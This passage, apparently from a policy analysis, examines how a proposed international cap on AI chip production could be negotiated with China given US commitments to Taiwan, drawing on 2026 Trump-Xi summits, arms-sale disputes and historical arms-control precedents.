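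In July 2024 China suspended talks with the United States on arms control and nuclear proliferation, and blamed US arms sales to Taiwan. China gave up little, since the two sides had held only one round, in November 2023, and it had no wish to limit its growing arsenal. A similar suspension could do more harm under a chip cap, because inspectors might lose access to Chinese fabs for months while Taiwanese and South Korean fabs remained bound by their limits.

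US arms sales do not always end China's cooperation with the US. After the record package of December 2025, Xi Jinping still met President Trump three times in 2026 and agreed to a dialogue on AI. Beijing seems to choose which talks to suspend, and it would probably be slower to leave a cap it found useful.

A defence treaty would provoke Beijing much more, because it would undo one of the terms on which Beijing established relations with Washington in 1979.

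Beijing would also object if Taiwan signed the cap as a state. But the IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear plants, even though Taiwan is not a member, under an arrangement that includes the United States. A similar arrangement could cover TSMC without settling Taiwan's status.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Xi warned Trump in Beijing in May that their countries could "come into conflict" if Washington handled Taiwan improperly, according to ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026). The two leaders said little about Taiwan at their September summit in Washington. When they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi raised it again, and Trump said the United States does not support "Taiwan independence", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

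This wording comes from the Chinese account, and Washington had not published its own when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared. English versions of the Chinese wording also differ. In Xinhua's report, Xi says the United States "should do the right thing", while ABC News quotes Xinhua as saying the United States "must keep doing the right thing". The second version implies that Beijing approved of what Washington was already doing, which then included holding back Taiwan's $14 billion arms package.

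Beijing has long wanted American presidents to say they *oppose* Taiwanese independence. A president who simply does not support it can stay neutral and accept any outcome the two sides agree to peacefully. If he opposed it, he would be taking a position against one possible outcome, and Beijing could then ask him to put pressure on Taipei. Trump's reported words stop short of opposition, but Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times (2026) that they were an important part of the talks.

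The US and Chinese governments agreed in September to hold what Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, with a meeting due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two governments expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik (2026, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*).

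None of this limits chips, and the incident channel still needs rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to disclose. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the two countries' relationship would allow. He said China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up. If China believes that, it has little reason to accept a cap.

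Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expected Trump and Xi to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which had not yet taken place at the start of the month. They could discuss AI again there, but a chip cap is an unlikely subject because Trump has rejected an AI slowdown.

### Restraint on Taiwan in exchange for China's signature

Conversely, Washington could offer Beijing restraint on Taiwan if China joined the cap. It could say that it opposes Taiwanese independence, pause arms deliveries to Taiwan or set a date for ending sales. This might appeal to Xi more than anything else Washington could offer. But setting an end date or giving Beijing a say over the sales would break at least one of the Six Assurances.

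Taipei would then want more for its own consent. In the earlier invented example, the cap cost Taiwan $30 billion a year, and the $14 billion package was worth $10 billion a year in lower risk of a lost war. If Washington cancelled the package to please Beijing, Taiwan would need $40 billion a year to break even. It would also have less faith in any American promise counted toward the $40 billion.

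Washington might try to impose the cap on Taiwan instead, using tariffs or its control over tools and chip designs. That could work for a time, because Taiwan has few other protectors. But weaker American support would make China more likely to gain control of TSMC's plants.

Beijing might not accept a cap in exchange for US restraint that it can get without joining one. Daily Sabah's *Trump hails Xi summit as China quietly gains the upper hand* quotes Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group as saying that China had already gained on Taiwan and on technology controls while the United States had gained nothing. She may be too harsh, since Washington did tighten its chip controls that week. But Taiwan has waited most of a year for its weapons, and China has not limited its chip production in return.

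### Ways around the conflict

The four producers and the United States could begin a cap alone and invite China later. Going by Epoch's figures, they would have about two years before Chinese output mattered much, and Washington could give Taiwan its guarantee before China joined the talks. But waiting would strengthen China's position. Its output could rise from 4% of the capped total to more than half, and it could then demand a larger quota and the withdrawal of Taiwan's guarantee as conditions for joining.

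Washington could instead offer China a concession unrelated to Taiwan, most obviously a larger share of production. A freeze at 2026 levels would leave Nvidia with 26 times Huawei's output. Beijing already refuses to limit its nuclear arsenal until the United States and Russia make deep cuts in theirs, as Kang recounts in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*. Each of those countries has roughly eight times as many warheads as China, a smaller gap than the one in chips. This suggests that Beijing would reject a simple freeze even if Taiwan never came up.

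A larger Chinese quota would take production from US allies. If Huawei received 20% of its and Nvidia's combined 2026 output, it could make more than five times as much as it does now. Nvidia's production, which depends on TSMC and South Korean memory, would have to fall by 17%. Taiwan and South Korea would then be harder to persuade to accept a cap, because they would lose current sales as well as growth.

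Selling China finished accelerators would avoid this, but Beijing wants its own industry. UDN reports that Chinese regulators have privately told companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips. Relaxing the controls on chipmaking tools might interest Beijing more, but the tools would let China expand production quickly if it later left the cap. Congress is also moving toward tighter controls. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute expects it to pass several new restrictions on chip exports in the coming months, according to Fakti.

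A private assurance would let Xi accept a cap without appearing to tolerate American support for Taiwan. Washington could make a public promise to Taipei while privately telling Beijing what the United States would not do, such as base troops on the island. Richard Nixon similarly told Premier Zhou Enlai in private in February 1972 that he would not support Taiwanese independence and intended to normalise relations with China in his second term, but he resigned before he could normalise them. Beijing would remember that a president's private promise may mean little after he leaves office, and Taipei would suspect secret terms even if there were none.

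Parallel assurances would be public promises to both Taipei and Beijing. Washington could tell Taipei that it would keep supplying weapons as long as China threatened the island, and tell Beijing that it would sell fewer if China moved forces away from the Strait. China would have a way to reduce arms sales, and Taiwan would become safer whichever course Beijing chose. This is probably the best of the four options for Taipei, because it doesn't have to give up its own security to win China's consent.

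It is also close to what Reagan intended in 1982, and Beijing rejected the condition then because it regards the use of force against Taiwan as an internal matter. The concessions would also be unequal, because China could move missiles and aircraft back within days, while Taiwan might wait years for weapons Washington had cancelled.

### Could a firm allied bloc bring China in?

Some would argue that Washington should not soften its promises, because Beijing will negotiate only when it faces a united bloc. NATO's experience with nuclear missiles in Europe supports this view. In 1979 NATO decided to deploy new American missiles there while offering the Soviet Union talks on limiting them. Soviet negotiators walked out when the missiles arrived in 1983, but they returned in 1985, and two years later Washington and Moscow agreed to ban the entire class. A Chinese walkout over Taiwan might also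 be temporary, though the Soviet change in position owed much to a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

China's current position gives the argument some support. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that China needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls". A bloc that controls the supply of EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory could offer to stop tightening export controls on them if China joined the cap. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026) claim that the move to domestic chips is now irreversible whatever Washington does. They have an incentive to sound confident, but each year of Chinese investment does weaken the threat of tighter controls.

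A capped bloc could not gain leverage by adding chips, as NATO did by adding missiles, so China would lose little by staying out unless the bloc could credibly threaten to expand production again. The members could agree that their cap would lapse if Chinese output passed a tenth of their own. If Nvidia's output were frozen at its 2026 level, that threshold would be 2.3 million H100 equivalents, more than twice what Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2028 with Chinese-made memory. Beijing would have to choose between joining and restarting a race in which it was far behind. To keep the threat credible, the allies would need to maintain spare capacity and have reliable intelligence on Chinese fabs.

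The bloc would not need a treaty to defend Taiwan to have power over China's chip industry, because ASML's machines and Korean memory would be just as hard for China to replace without one. Taiwan might still demand the treaty before it joined, and Washington would then have to decide whether TSMC's participation was worth the greater risk that China would stay out of the cap.
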